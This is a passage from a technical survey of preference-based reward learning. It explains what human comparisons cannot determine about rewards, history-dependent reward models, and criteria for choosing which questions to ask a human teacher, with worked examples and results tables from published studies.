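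The results on object manipulation were less consistent. One version failed completely at both pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole. With 10,000 answers, the other did no better than PEBBLE at pressing the button, but improved from 28% to 47% at sweeping.

These experiments show that knowledge of how the environment responds can reduce the number of answers a program needs, but they don't show how well the resulting rewards transfer to other environments. A description trained to predict the next state in one environment might be less useful in another.

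### What comparisons cannot determine

We have already seen that adding a constant to the reward of every step doesn't affect comparisons between segments of equal length. If the reward is r, the constant is c and the two segments have T₁ and T₂ steps, the difference in score becomes

$$\sum_{\sigma^1} (r + c) - \sum_{\sigma^2} (r + c) = \sum_{\sigma^1} r - \sum_{\sigma^2} r + c\,(T_1 - T_2)$$

The last term is zero when T₁ = T₂, so we cannot learn c from such answers, however many we collect. But if the agent's runs vary in length, c can change which behaviour is best. Suppose a robot can leave a maze after 50 steps or wander until a time limit of 200. With a reward of −1 per step, the returns are −50 and −200, so leaving is better. If we add 2 to the reward for every step, the returns become 50 and 200, so wandering is better.

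Metcalf and colleagues used segments of 50 steps and noted that a simulated teacher would need segments of varying length if the reward were a constant penalty per step. With equal lengths, every segment would have the same return, and the teacher would judge every pair a tie. Normalizing the learned rewards to a mean of zero, as Christiano's team did, doesn't recover the missing information. It would turn a constant penalty into a reward of zero everywhere, which would give the robot no incentive to leave the maze.

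Comparisons between runs of different length can determine the constant added to each step's reward. If the teacher prefers the 50-step run, the version with 2 added to every step predicts the wrong preference. But this assumes the teacher judges a run by its total reward. A person who compares a two-second clip with a four-second clip of the same walk may not mean that the longer one is worth twice as much.

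Time shares don't have this ambiguity. Adding c to every weight adds c to the score of every run, whatever its length, so the ranking never changes. But, as described earlier, a score based on time shares cannot penalise a run for taking longer.

Comparisons may also not determine which events in a run should be rewarded. For example, if a teacher compares trajectories of a parcel-delivery robot in which every pickup leads to one delivery, a reward of 10 for each pickup gives the same totals as a reward of 10 for each delivery. But a robot trained on the pickup reward could earn it repeatedly by picking up the same parcel and putting it down again. Shorter clips help because some show a pickup without a delivery.

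As Wirth and colleagues point out, the program only needs to learn a reward that leads to the same optimal policy as the teacher's, even if the two rewards differ. In the parcel example, the pickup reward fits all the answers but leads to a different optimal policy.

### When a judgement depends on what came before

A reward for single steps assumes that the current state and action contain everything relevant to the teacher's judgement, which is called the Markov property. This assumption fails if, for example, a treasure is valuable only after the agent has collected a key, but the state contains only the agent's position. The same step into the treasure room then deserves a reward in one run and nothing in another. Using the share of time the agent spends in each state doesn't solve this either, because the shares are the same whether the agent visits the key or the treasure first.

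Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, add a memory to the reward model. The return of a trajectory becomes

$$G = \sum_t R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t)$$

where h is a summary of the run so far and δ is the rule that updates it. The program learns both the reward R and the update rule. The summary can stand for something about the environment that the state leaves out, such as the key. It can also stand for something about the viewer, such as a mood that earlier events have affected.

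The technique comes from multiple-instance learning, in which a program is given a label for a whole group of items and has to infer a label for each item. Here the group is a trajectory and the items are its steps. Akrour and colleagues had suggested a related technique in 2012 for finding the fragments of a demonstration that the teacher liked or disliked.

Early and colleagues compared four models on five tasks that they designed so that the reward depended on history. Three of the models used an LSTM, a kind of neural network that carries a summary forward from step to step. One of these produced only a score for the whole trajectory. To get rewards from it, they scored the run up to each step and subtracted the score up to the step before. On the task with the key, the mean squared errors were as follows:

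| Model | Error in return | Error in step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| No memory, scores each step | 7.764 | 0.011 |
| Memory, scores the whole trajectory | 0.360 | 0.010 |
| Memory, scores each step | 0.488 | 0.002 |
| Memory and direct access to the current step, scores each step | 0.391 | 0.001 |

This comparison of returns and rewards is more controlled than the others in this section. The model that scored whole trajectories predicted their returns best, but its step rewards were about as inaccurate as those of the model without memory. A model can therefore predict how good a trajectory was without identifying which steps made it good.

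Early and colleagues then trained agents on the rewards from the models with memory. They also included the learned summary in the agent's state, because the agent should go for the treasure only once it has the key. Agents that received the true rewards without this information did poorly.

In the hardest task, a spacecraft had to land, stay on the pad for 50 time steps, take off again and hover. Only agents trained with the last model in the table reliably learned to hover. The other model that scored each step also failed, so scoring steps was not enough by itself. On this task and one other, agents trained with the last model did better than agents trained with the true reward and the true hidden information, perhaps because what the model had learned was easier to train on.

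The results reveal little about how often human judgements depend on history, because the researchers built that dependence into every task. The labels were also exact returns computed by a program, which contain much more information than comparisons. To imitate human error, the researchers randomly swapped some labels. On nearly every measure, they had to swap at least 30% before the best model became as inaccurate as the model without memory was with correct labels.

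*Preference Transformer* (2023), by Kim and colleagues, applies a similar idea to real human comparisons. It uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to compute a reward for each step from that step and all earlier ones. It also gives each step a weight. *PEARL* (2023), a method for carrying preferences over from one robot task to another, writes out the resulting prediction:

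$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_t w_t^1 \hat r_t^1\right)}{\exp\left(\sum_t w_t^1 \hat r_t^1\right) + \exp\left(\sum_t w_t^2 \hat r_t^2\right)}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with a weighted sum of rewards in place of the plain sum. The weights let a few moments dominate the judgement. Suppose a robot takes two good steps, with a reward of 1 each, and then falls, with a reward of −4. With equal weights of one third, the score is −0.67. If the fall gets a weight of 0.8 and the two steps get 0.1 each, the score is −3, which is closer to how a person might judge a clip that ends in a fall.

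The network calculates each step's weight from the complete segment, so the weights aren't available until the segment ends. The rewards, however, depend only on the past, and Kim and colleagues used them to train agents on navigation, walking and object manipulation. Their results show that a history-dependent model can learn from people's answers, which Early's experiments did not test.

### One score for a whole answer: language models

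A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token counts as an action, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the complete answer is a trajectory. The reward model usually gives one score to the complete answer, so it has learned a return, despite its name.

Some of the difficulties in robotics don't arise in text generation. The state contains all the text so far, so a score that depends on an early sentence can still count as a reward for the last token. The next state is also known exactly, since it is the current text plus one token. The program can go back to any point in an answer and try a different continuation, as Fürnkranz's rollouts started from chosen states in a simulator.

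A single score for a whole answer leaves the credit assignment problem unsolved. If a ten-line proof fails because of a mistake in line four, a low score doesn't show which line was wrong. Some reward models therefore score each line of a solution, or even each token. This gives the training algorithm more precise feedback, but someone or something has to judge the individual lines, whereas a person can often tell which of two answers is better without finding the exact mistake.

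Adding up token scores also brings back the problem of the constant. If the learned scores are all slightly too high, a longer answer gets a higher total simply because it has more tokens. With one score per answer, a constant shifts all answers equally, so their ranking doesn't change.

If a line's score estimates the chance that the solution will end up correct, it is a value, not a reward. Adding up such scores would again favour length, because a correct solution with ten lines at 0.9 each would total 9, and an equally good one with five lines would total 4.5. Subtracting each line's score from the next one avoids this, because the differences add up to the last score minus the first. Early and colleagues used the same kind of subtraction on their whole-trajectory model, but it often gave poor step rewards even when the predicted returns were accurate.

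## How can a learner measure which question is worth asking?

Whether a program learns a return or a reward, it has to choose which pair of behaviours to show the teacher next. Most methods score each candidate pair and ask about the one with the highest score. The right scoring formula depends on how the program will use the answers.

### Accurate everywhere, or good enough to act on?

A program may need to know the teacher's utility function accurately everywhere, so that it can predict preferences in new situations. Or it may only need to find a good policy for one task, which often takes much less knowledge.

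Suppose a delivery robot loses 1 point for every 100 metres it travels, plus an unknown penalty for every 100 metres of asphalt. The penalty is 0, 2 or 8 points, each equally likely. The robot can take a direct route of 500 metres, 300 of them asphalt, or a detour of 700 metres without asphalt.

| Asphalt penalty | Score of direct route | Score of detour | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | −7 | Direct |
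| 2 | −11 | −7 | Detour |
| 8 | −29 | −7 | Detour |

The robot could ask the teacher to choose between these two routes. If the teacher makes no mistakes, the answer shows whether the penalty is 0, and the robot can then choose the right route. It could instead ask about two routes elsewhere in town, one with 100 metres of asphalt and one with 600 metres of footpath. That answer shows whether the penalty is 8.

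Each question separates one of three equally likely penalties from the other two, so both reveal the same amount about the penalty. But if the teacher picks the asphalt in the second question, the penalty could still be 0 or 2, so the robot doesn't know which route to take. The second question is more useful to a robot that will later work on other streets, where the difference between 2 and 8 may matter.

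In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual criteria can waste questions by trying to identify every parameter of the reward, since many parameter settings may give the same reward and many rewards may lead to the same behaviour. Their method only tries to distinguish reward functions that differ in a chosen respect, such as the order in which they rank all behaviours. They report better results than with mutual information (explained below) in a synthetic environment, an assistive robotics task and a language task.

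APRIL's expected utility of selection also serves the second aim, because it favours trajectories that the teacher may like. Volume removal and mutual information serve the first aim.

### Volume removal

APRIL kept a version space, the set of weight vectors that agree with every answer so far. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, chose the question whose answer would remove as much of this space as possible. In their method, as in *Programming by Feedback*, an answer can lower a weight vector's probability without ruling it out.

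As Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, write it, the program looks for the pair of trajectories A and B that solves

$$\max_{A,\,B}\ \min\left\{\ \mathbb{E}_w\left[1 - P(A \succ B \mid w)\right],\ \ \mathbb{E}_w\left[1 - P(B \succ A \mid w)\right]\ \right\}$$

The utility of a trajectory is a weighted sum of its features, with weights w. If the teacher prefers trajectory A to B, each possible weight vector keeps a share P(A ≻ B | w) of its probability and loses the rest. The volume that this answer removes is the average loss over the program's current probability distribution for w. The answer isn't known in advance, so the program scores the question by the smaller of the average losses for the two possible answers.

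The two averages add up to 1, so the smaller one can't exceed one half. It reaches one half when the program, averaging over its beliefs, gives each answer a 50% chance.

Unfortunately, a pair of identical trajectories also meets this condition. Every weight vector predicts a 50% chance of either answer, so every weight vector loses half its probability whichever one the teacher picks. The answer removes half the volume, which is the maximum. But probabilities have to add up to 1, so the program then doubles them all, which returns them to their values before the question.

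Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that a pair of identical trajectories is a global optimum of volume removal when the objective averages over the possible answers. In their example of an almost identical pair, a household robot is learning how fast to move and treats every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely. To halve the range, it asks whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, a difference hardly anyone could notice.

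Volume removal works fairly well in practice, even though a question comparing two identical trajectories removes as much volume as any question can. Bıyık and colleagues explain that the search for the best pair usually gets stuck at a local optimum, which can be more informative than the global one. The theoretical guarantees for volume removal don't rule out questions about identical trajectories, because they concern only the volume removed.

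### Mutual information

Bıyık and colleagues replaced volume removal with mutual information, which measures how much the answer y is expected to tell the program about the weights:

$$I(w; y) = H(y) - \mathbb{E}_w\left[H(y \mid w)\right]$$

H is the entropy, a measure of unpredictability. If one answer has probability p and the other 1 − p, then

$$H = -p \log_2 p - (1 - p) \log_2 (1 - p)$$

This entropy is 1 bit when p is one half and 0 when the answer is certain. The first term of the mutual information is the predictive entropy, which measures the program's uncertainty about the answer. The second term measures the uncertainty that would remain even if the teacher's weights were known, because the teacher sometimes answers inconsistently. Only the difference between the two terms is information about the weights.

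For example, suppose the program assigns equal probability to two hypotheses about the teacher. For one pair of trajectories, the teacher has a 50% chance of preferring the first under either hypothesis. The predictive entropy is 1 bit, the maximum, but the entropy under each hypothesis is also 1 bit, so the answer carries no information about which hypothesis is correct.

For another pair, the first hypothesis gives a 90% chance that the teacher picks the first trajectory, and the second gives 10%. The average is again 50%, so the predictive entropy is 1 bit. But under either hypothesis the teacher's answer is fairly predictable, with an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the answer provides about 0.53 bits of information about which hypothesis is right. If the teacher picks the first trajectory, the probability of the first hypothesis rises from 50% to 90%. Volume removal scores this pair the same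 as the useless one, because both would remove half the volume.

Mutual information is closely related to Wilson's expected belief change, which also compares beliefs before and after an answer. In practice, the program draws M weight vectors from its current beliefs and estimates the mutual information as

$$I \approx \frac{1}{M} \sum_{y} \sum_{w} P(y \mid w) \log_2 \frac{P(y \mid w)}{\bar P(y)}$$

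where P̄(y) is the average prediction over the sample. The work is of the same order as for volume removal, since both need one predicted probability for each weight vector and candidate pair. With 100 weight vectors and the 500,000 candidate pairs in Bıyık's simulations, that is 50 million predictions for each question.

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two criteria on four simulated tasks: an abstract linear system, driving, tossing an object into a basket, and reaching with a robot arm. They drew 100 hidden weight vectors at random and measured how closely the learned weights matched them in direction. The learner improved faster with mutual information on all four tasks. The simulated teacher also made fewer mistakes when answering questions chosen this way, especially early on.

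Fifteen real people then answered questions about driving and tossing, and 12 answered questions about a physical Fetch robot. Each participant answered 15 questions chosen by each criterion, in random order, without knowing which criterion had chosen which question. People found the mutual-information questions easier in all three environments. In driving and tossing, volume removal also produced significantly more pairs that people couldn't tell apart, and people preferred the final behaviour learned with mutual information.

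The criterion uses the Bradley–Terry model to estimate which questions people find easy, so it treats a question as easy when the scores are far apart. But a person may struggle to compare a fast, rough drive with a slow, smooth one, even if the model gives them very different scores. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on how accurately it models the person.

One improvement to that model is to let people answer "about equal". Let δ be the smallest difference the teacher reliably notices, and let k′ be the other trajectory in the pair. The probabilities become

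$$P(k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\delta + U(k') - U(k)}}, \qquad P(\text{equal}) = \left(e^{2\delta} - 1\right) P(1)\, P(2)$$

With δ = 1, the teacher calls two equally good trajectories "about equal" 46% of the time. When their scores differ by 3, this falls to about 10%. With this option available, identical trajectories are no longer the best choice for volume removal, because "about equal" is the most likely answer. The option improved volume removal, but learning was still faster with mutual information.

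### When to stop asking

Mutual information also gives the program a reason to stop. Bıyık and colleagues assign each question a cost, such as the time it takes to answer, and choose the question with the highest value of

$$I(w; y) - c(\text{question})$$

The program stops asking if even the best question has a negative value. This rule is provably optimal because the program has less to learn from the remaining questions as it goes, so no later question is expected to be worth more than the best one now.

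The designer still has to decide how many bits of information a minute of someone's time is worth. Bits are also a poor measure of a question's value when the program only needs a good policy. In the delivery example, the question that distinguished a penalty of 8 gave as many bits as the one that determined the route, so the rule would have rated them equally.

### Disagreement and entropy for neural networks

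These formulas need a probability distribution over the teacher's utility function, which is manageable when that function is a weighted sum of a few features. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that doesn't require a weighted sum. A neural network has too many weights for an exact distribution over them to be practical, so most methods with deep networks use rougher measures of uncertainty.

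Christiano's program chooses pairs on which its reward models disagree. Each of the K models predicts the chance that the teacher prefers the first segment, and disagreement is the variance of these predictions:

$$\text{disagreement} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(P_k - \bar P\right)^2$$

The simpler alternative, which needs only one reward model, is to maximise predictive entropy. This favours pairs where the predicted probability of preferring either option is near 50%. Lee and colleagues offered both criteria in PEBBLE.

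For a question with two answers, predictive entropy and volume removal rank all candidates identically if they use the same beliefs, because both depend only on how close the average prediction is to 50%. Entropy therefore has the same weakness for similar pairs. The following table applies all four criteria to two equally likely hypotheses:

| Predictions | Volume removed | Predictive entropy (bits) | Disagreement | Mutual information (bits) |
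|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.160 | 0.53 |
| 70% and 30% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.040 | 0.12 |
| 99% and 65% | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.029 | 0.17 |

Disagreement correctly gives the first pair a score of zero, but it differs from mutual information on the last two rows. On the last pair, the teacher has an 18% chance of giving the less expected answer. That answer would be very informative, because it would lower the probability of the first hypothesis from 50% to 3%. Disagreement measures only the gap between the predictions, which is smaller here than for the pair above.

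A program with several reward models could easily compute mutual information as well as disagreement, the variance of the models' predictions. Mutual information is the entropy of the average prediction, P̄, minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. When the predictions are close together, it is roughly the variance divided by 1.39 × P̄(1 − P̄), so the same variance counts for more when the average prediction is near 0% or 100%.

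However, a few networks only crudely approximate a full distribution. They have the same architecture and train on many of the same answers, so they may all make the same mistake. If every model wrongly rewards arm-swinging, their predictions will agree, and neither disagreement nor mutual information will reveal the error.

Disagreement and entropy match neither of the two aims exactly. Choosing questions by these measures reduces errors in predicting the teacher's answers on recorded clips. Those clips come from the agent's own policies, so the reward model becomes more accurate in situations the agent reaches. But neither formula accounts for whether a better prediction would change the policy.

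### Choosing several questions at once

Finding the best question can take longer than answering it. In Bıyık and Sadigh's experiments, choosing questions one at a time took an average of 79 to 189 seconds per question, depending on the task, because after every answer the program had to sample new weight vectors from its belief distribution and search for a new pair of trajectories.

The batch methods chose ten questions at a time and updated the learner's beliefs only after all ten answers. This cut the average time per question to between 4 and 6 seconds. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of batching, because the batch methods chose from 500,000 pairs prepared in advance, while the slower method searched a continuous space of trajectories. With batches, a learner can also send questions to several people at once.

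However, the ten highest-scoring questions may be nearly the same. In the example with predictions of 90% and 10%, one answer carries 0.53 bits. If the program asks a second question with the same predictions and the teacher's mistakes are independent, the two answers together carry 0.74 bits. The second question adds only 0.21 bits, although it has the same score as the first. Ideally, the program would maximise the information in the whole batch, but there are far too many possible batches to check.

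Bıyık and Sadigh tested four approximations, all based on volume removal. Each describes a question by the difference between the features of its two trajectories:

- Greedy selection takes the ten questions with the highest scores and ignores redundancy.
- Medoid selection takes the 200 best questions, sorts them into ten clusters, and asks the most central question in each.
- Boundary medoid selection does the same, but considers only questions on the outer boundary of the 200.
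- Successive elimination finds the two most similar questions among the 200 and removes the one with the lower score. It repeats this until ten are left.

Suppose the program has to choose two of four questions, each described by a single number. These numbers are 1.0, 1.1, 2.0 and 3.5, and the questions' scores are 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.90. Greedy selection would take the first two, which are almost the same question. Successive elimination removes the question at 1.1, then the one at 2.0, and asks those at 1.0 and 3.5.

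On an abstract linear task, successive elimination did best on average of the four batch methods and greedy selection did worst, but choosing questions one at a time did better than any of them. The one-at-a-time method did poorly on two other tasks, a lunar lander and the tossing robot, possibly because its search got stuck at local optima. With batches of ten, the theoretical guarantee is weaker by a factor of ten, because in the worst case nine of the ten questions contribute nothing.

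In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, Biyik and Anari (2024) use a determinantal point process, which gives each possible batch a probability that falls when its members are similar. For two questions with quality scores q₁ and q₂ and similarity s between 0 and 1, the probability is proportional to

$$q_1^2\, q_2^2\, (1 - s^2)$$

A similarity of 0.9 multiplies the chance of choosing the pair by 0.19, and a similarity of 0.1 multiplies it by 0.99, so the program can trade quality against variety in a single formula. Choosing a set of measurements before seeing any results is a more general problem, which statisticians call optimal design.

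### Picking recorded behaviour or constructing new behaviour

A criterion can only select from the candidate questions available. Christiano's program and PEBBLE pick clips from behaviour the agent has already produced, which takes little computation. If no recorded clip shows how the robot behaves near a fragile object, no criterion can select a question about it. Sadigh's method constructs trajectories for each question, subject to the physics of the car and the movements of other traffic. It can produce behaviour that no policy has shown yet, but it must solve a difficult optimisation problem for every question.

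Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, construct the environment as well. If every route to a customer is asphalt, no pair of routes can show how much the teacher dislikes asphalt. A program that can change the surface of one street in simulation can ask about it. CRED chooses a question as follows:

1. It proposes an environment, such as a street map with particular surfaces.
2. It draws weight vectors from its current beliefs and keeps a varied subset.
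3. For each of these weight vectors, it computes the trajectory that would be best if those were the teacher's true weights.
4. It calculates the mutual information for every pair of these trajectories and keeps the best pair.
5. It uses the result to propose a more promising environment, and repeats the process a fixed number of times before asking the best question it has found.

The third step makes the trajectories differ in ways that matter to some possible teacher. It also keeps them sensible, because each is the best way to satisfy some set of preferences.

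Tung and colleagues tested CRED on landing a spacecraft, moving a cup over a cluttered table, and delivering food through a street network. They simulated ten users with different weights, and measured the correlation between the true and learned rewards over a grid of possible features. The correlation reached 0.998 for landing, 0.979 for the table and 0.906 for navigation. It passed 0.95 within four questions for landing and ten for the table.

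CRED did better than both baselines on all three tasks. One baseline also used mutual information, but picked from random trajectories in a fixed environment. The other built trajectories from the average of the current beliefs, with some random variation, and levelled off at around 0.6. CRED became slower or less accurate when Tung and colleagues removed either the trajectories for rival weights or the search for environments. Choosing environments at random was usually worse too, but one version with random trajectories in random environments was competitive on navigation.

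Random trajectories were harder for people to interpret. In a study with 25 participants, each person answered six questions per task for each method. The median results were as follows:

| Method | Correlation, table | Correlation, navigation | Ease of comparison (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 | 6.0 |
| Random trajectories, random environments | 0.75 | 0.57 | 4.5 |
| Average beliefs, fixed environment | 0.51 | 0.38 | 5.0 |

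The difference between 0.97 and 0.75 on the table task was not statistically significant. Tung and colleagues wanted to compare the learned reward with a known one, so they told participants what to prefer, such as keeping the cup away from electronics. The study therefore shows that people could answer CRED's questions accurately, but it doesn't test how well CRED learns people's own preferences.

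CRED's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. It has to plan a trajectory for each sampled weight vector in every environment it evaluates, and in the landing task this means training reinforcement learning agents. It also needs a simulator in which it can change the environment.

El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences*, tested both picking and constructing on the same problem. They used model predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly plans a short way ahead and carries out only the first action of each plan. The controller had to bring three masses connected by springs to rest, and the program had to learn the function that the controller minimises when it plans. A simulated teacher preferred the trajectory that settled sooner, or the one with the lower peak force if both settled at the same time.

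The picking method chose from 280 recorded pairs. It multiplied a measure of uncertainty by a measure of variety:

$$a = \left(0.5 - \lvert P - 0.5 \rvert\right) \times \left(D + d\right)$$

P is the predicted chance that the teacher prefers the first trajectory, D is the distance to the most similar pair the teacher has already judged, and d is the distance between the pair's two trajectories. El Hasnaouy and colleagues added d because two nearly identical trajectories always have nearly equal scores, so the preference between them always looks uncertain. Using both distances usually worked better than using only one.

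The constructing method picked a new starting state far from the earlier ones. From there, it compared a trajectory from the latest learned controller with one from a randomly chosen earlier controller.

Both methods started with 20 random comparisons and added 20 more. El Hasnaouy and colleagues compared the results with a controller that learned from all 300 available comparisons:

| Training data | Average settling time (steps) | Longest settling time (steps) |
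|---|---|---|
| All 300 comparisons | 8.86 | 17 |
| 40 comparisons, the last 20 picked | 8.48 | 13 |
| 40 comparisons, the last 20 constructed | 9.55 | 19 |

From each of 200 starting states, the teacher judged each method's controller against one trained on 300 comparisons. The teacher preferred the picking method's controller in 101 cases and the constructing method's in 98. In 61 of those 98 cases, the constructing method's controller settled as fast as the one trained on 300 comparisons and used less force.

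The count of 40 comparisons excludes part of the teacher's work. In each of the 20 rounds, the program trained two controllers and kept the one with the better worst-case settling time, which it measured directly. El Hasnaouy and colleagues point out that a real user would have to make this choice. That would bring the total to about 60 judgements.

Constructing questions helped much more in CRED than here, perhaps because of the recorded behaviour. El Hasnaouy's 280 pairs came from ten controllers designed for the task, so the program had good material to choose from, whereas CRED's picking baseline had only random trajectories. The constructing method in the control study also had no measure of how informative a question would be, and El Hasnaouy and colleagues note that it doesn't explore deliberately and can get stuck.

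### Getting more than one comparison from an answer

The learner can also save the teacher's time by reusing segments he has already judged. If he prefers B to A and later C to B, the learner can infer without asking that he prefers C to A, provided that his preferences are not circular.

SeqRank (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compares each new segment with one the teacher has already seen. One version uses the most recent segment, and the other uses the best so far, as APRIL did. In the second version, a new segment that beats the best one must also be better than all the earlier ones. If it loses, the program learns about only one pair.

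If the segments arrive in random order and the teacher makes no mistakes, the k-th segment is the best so far with probability 1/k, in which case comparing it with the previous best yields k − 1 comparisons. Ten segments need nine questions and yield about 14 comparisons on average. As the number of segments grows, the average approaches two comparisons per question. Comparing each segment with the one just before it yields only about 1.4 comparisons per question in the long run, because the program can combine answers only while the segments keep getting better or keep getting worse. Both methods also save viewing time, since only one segment in each question is new.

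LiRE, by Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), builds a complete ranking of segments. It compares a new segment with the middle of the list, then with the middle of the half where it belongs, and so on until it finds its place. Ranking 16 segments this way takes at most 49 questions and gives the order of all 120 pairs. The ranking also contains information about the strength of preferences. If A is above B and B is above C, the gap in utility between A and C must be larger than the gap between A and B. Separate comparisons of unrelated pairs don't show this.

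Comparisons inferred from earlier answers are worth less than new answers. A reward model that scores C above B and B above A already ranks C above A, so adding that pair to the training data mainly pushes the scores of C and A further apart.

These methods also spread mistakes. If the teacher accidentally prefers the tenth segment to the best so far, the program may record up to nine false comparisons. When a new segment is added to a ranked list, an error in the first comparison puts it in the wrong half. It ends up only slightly out of place if the two segments compared are of similar quality, but a misclick can move it much further.

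### The criteria compared

Ranking schemes can work with most of the criteria below, since a program can use a criterion to choose which segment to add to a list next.

| Criterion | What the program maximises | Main aim | Model of uncertainty | Cost of computing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume removal | Probability removed from the belief by the less helpful answer | Accurate utility | Distribution over weights | One prediction per sampled weight vector and candidate pair |
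| Mutual information | Expected information about the weights | Accurate utility | Distribution over weights, and a model of the teacher's errors | Same order as volume removal |
| Equivalence-based criterion (Ellis and colleagues) | Knowledge of the reward up to a chosen equivalence | Depends on the equivalence | Distribution over reward functions | Also has to compare reward functions with each other |
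| Expected utility of selection | Expected utility of the option the teacher picks | Good policy | Distribution over weights | Two ranking problems per trajectory in APRIL's approximation |
| Disagreement | Variance of the predicted answers | Accurate predictions on recorded clips | Several reward models | One prediction per model and candidate pair |
| Predictive entropy | Closeness of the predicted answer to 50% | Accurate predictions on recorded clips | One reward model is enough | One prediction per candidate pair |
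| Uncertainty times variety (El Hasnaouy and colleagues) | Uncertainty multiplied by distance | Good controller | One learned function and a distance measure | One prediction per pair, plus distances to all judged pairs |
| Successive elimination | Score and variety of a batch | Accurate utility | Distribution over weights | One belief update per batch, plus distances among the best candidates |
| CRED | Mutual information over trajectories and environments | Accurate utility, including in new environments | Distribution over weights | Planning for every sampled weight vector in every environment considered |

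## Does choosing queries beat asking at random?

Choosing queries does not always beat asking at random, although a good criterion should in principle find more useful questions. When Christiano and colleagues picked pairs at random instead of by disagreement in 2017, the agents did better on some tasks. Later researchers have offered several explanations for why selection helps less than expected, and have built a method on each.

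### The 2017 ablation

An ablation removes one part of a method to measure what that part contributes. Normally, the program drew ten times as many random pairs of clips as it needed and asked about those on which its three reward models disagreed most. In the ablation, it asked about random pairs instead and kept everything else the same. Another version also used random pairs but only one reward model, which shows how much of the benefit of several models comes from averaging their scores.

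A simulated teacher that made no mistakes answered all the questions. Each robot task had 700 answers and five runs, and each Atari game had 5,500 answers and three runs. Christiano and colleagues plotted the results for each task, but in their discussion they say only that choosing queries by disagreement made performance worse on some tasks, not which tasks or how much worse. With so few runs, some of the differences may be due to chance.

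The experiment rules out two possible causes of the result. The questions weren't confusing, because the teacher always knew which clip had the higher reward, and they weren't outdated, because the clips came from the agent's latest runs.

Christiano and colleagues call the variance of the predictions a crude approximation to the model's uncertainty. They would have preferred to estimate the expected value of the information in each answer, and cite Akrour's work as an example of this approach.

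Selecting queries can also give the reward model an unbalanced set of examples. Suppose one clip in 20 shows the robot tumbling, so about 10% of random pairs include a tumble. If the reward models disagree most about tumbles, a program that asks only about the tenth of candidate pairs with the most disagreement could ask about almost nothing else, and would learn little about ordinary walking.

### What B-Pref found

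Selection did better in B-Pref, the benchmark by Lee and colleagues. Its six simulated teachers are all versions of one program, which scores a segment of H steps by

$$G(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t$$

where r is the hidden reward. It then answers with the Bradley–Terry probabilities, after multiplying the difference in score by a number β that sets how reliable the teacher is. At β = 0 it answers at random, and as β grows it becomes perfect. Each imperfect teacher changes one setting:

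| Teacher | Setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | β = 1 | Errs mostly when the two scores are close |
| Mistakes | Flips 10% of answers | Errs equally often on easy and hard pairs |
| Short-sighted | γ = 0.9 | The last 10 steps of a 50-step clip carry 65% of the weight |
| Ties | Threshold on the difference in reward | Calls similar clips equal |
| Skips | Threshold on the better clip's reward | Refuses to compare two poor clips |

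The two thresholds rise as the agent improves, because each is 10% of the reward the current policy earns in an average clip. If the average is 30 points, the teacher calls two clips equal when their totals differ by less than 3, and skips a pair if both totals are below 3.

Lee and colleagues then compared ways of choosing questions for PEBBLE, the method that stores old experience and recalculates its rewards. They used one task, making a four-legged robot called Quadruped walk, with budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 questions and ten runs. The candidate pairs came from all the experience stored so far. They tried random choice, disagreement, entropy and coverage, which picks a varied set of pairs so that no candidate is far from the nearest chosen one. They also tried hybrids that shortlist uncertain pairs and then pick a varied set from the shortlist.

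Choosing queries by disagreement or entropy produced the best walkers. Choosing them by coverage did no better than choosing at random and took longer to compute. Varied questions are therefore not enough if the reward model can already predict most of the answers.

The uncertain pairs also included more ties. Lee and colleagues counted ties using the teacher that rates similar clips as equal, and found that disagreement and entropy still led to higher returns than schemes whose questions more often had a clear winner. A tie can be informative. If one reward model gives the first clip a 90% chance of winning and another gives it 10%, a tie shows that both are wrong and pulls both predictions towards 50%. This explains the result for disagreement better than the result for entropy, which favours pairs where the model's prediction is already close to 50%.

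The timing of the questions mattered less. Christiano's program asked most of its questions early, while PEBBLE spread them evenly. Lee and colleagues tested both schedules and a third that asked more questions later, using the same total number of questions and a perfect teacher. Starting with twice or half as many questions as the even schedule brought no large gain on most tasks.

B-Pref shows that choosing queries by uncertainty can beat choosing them at random with a deep reward model, but it compares selection schemes on only one task and with one learning algorithm. This result doesn't contradict the 2017 ablation, in which the effect of selection depended on the task.

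### Questions about behaviour the agent has abandoned

PEBBLE can query people about anything the agent has done. Suppose the agent has taken 500,000 steps, and only the last 50,000 resemble its current behaviour. Two clips drawn at random have an 81% chance of both showing old behaviour and a 1% chance of both showing current behaviour. People's answers may therefore improve the reward model's scores for clumsy early movements without helping the agent choose between its current options.

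Xiao Hu and colleagues called this problem query-policy misalignment in 2023 and proposed QPA (query-policy alignment). According to Ni and colleagues, QPA takes its questions from recent experience and also changes which experience the policy trains on most often. Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) point out in *PB²* that QPA picks at random among the recent clips. It therefore also serves as a random baseline with a better set of candidates.

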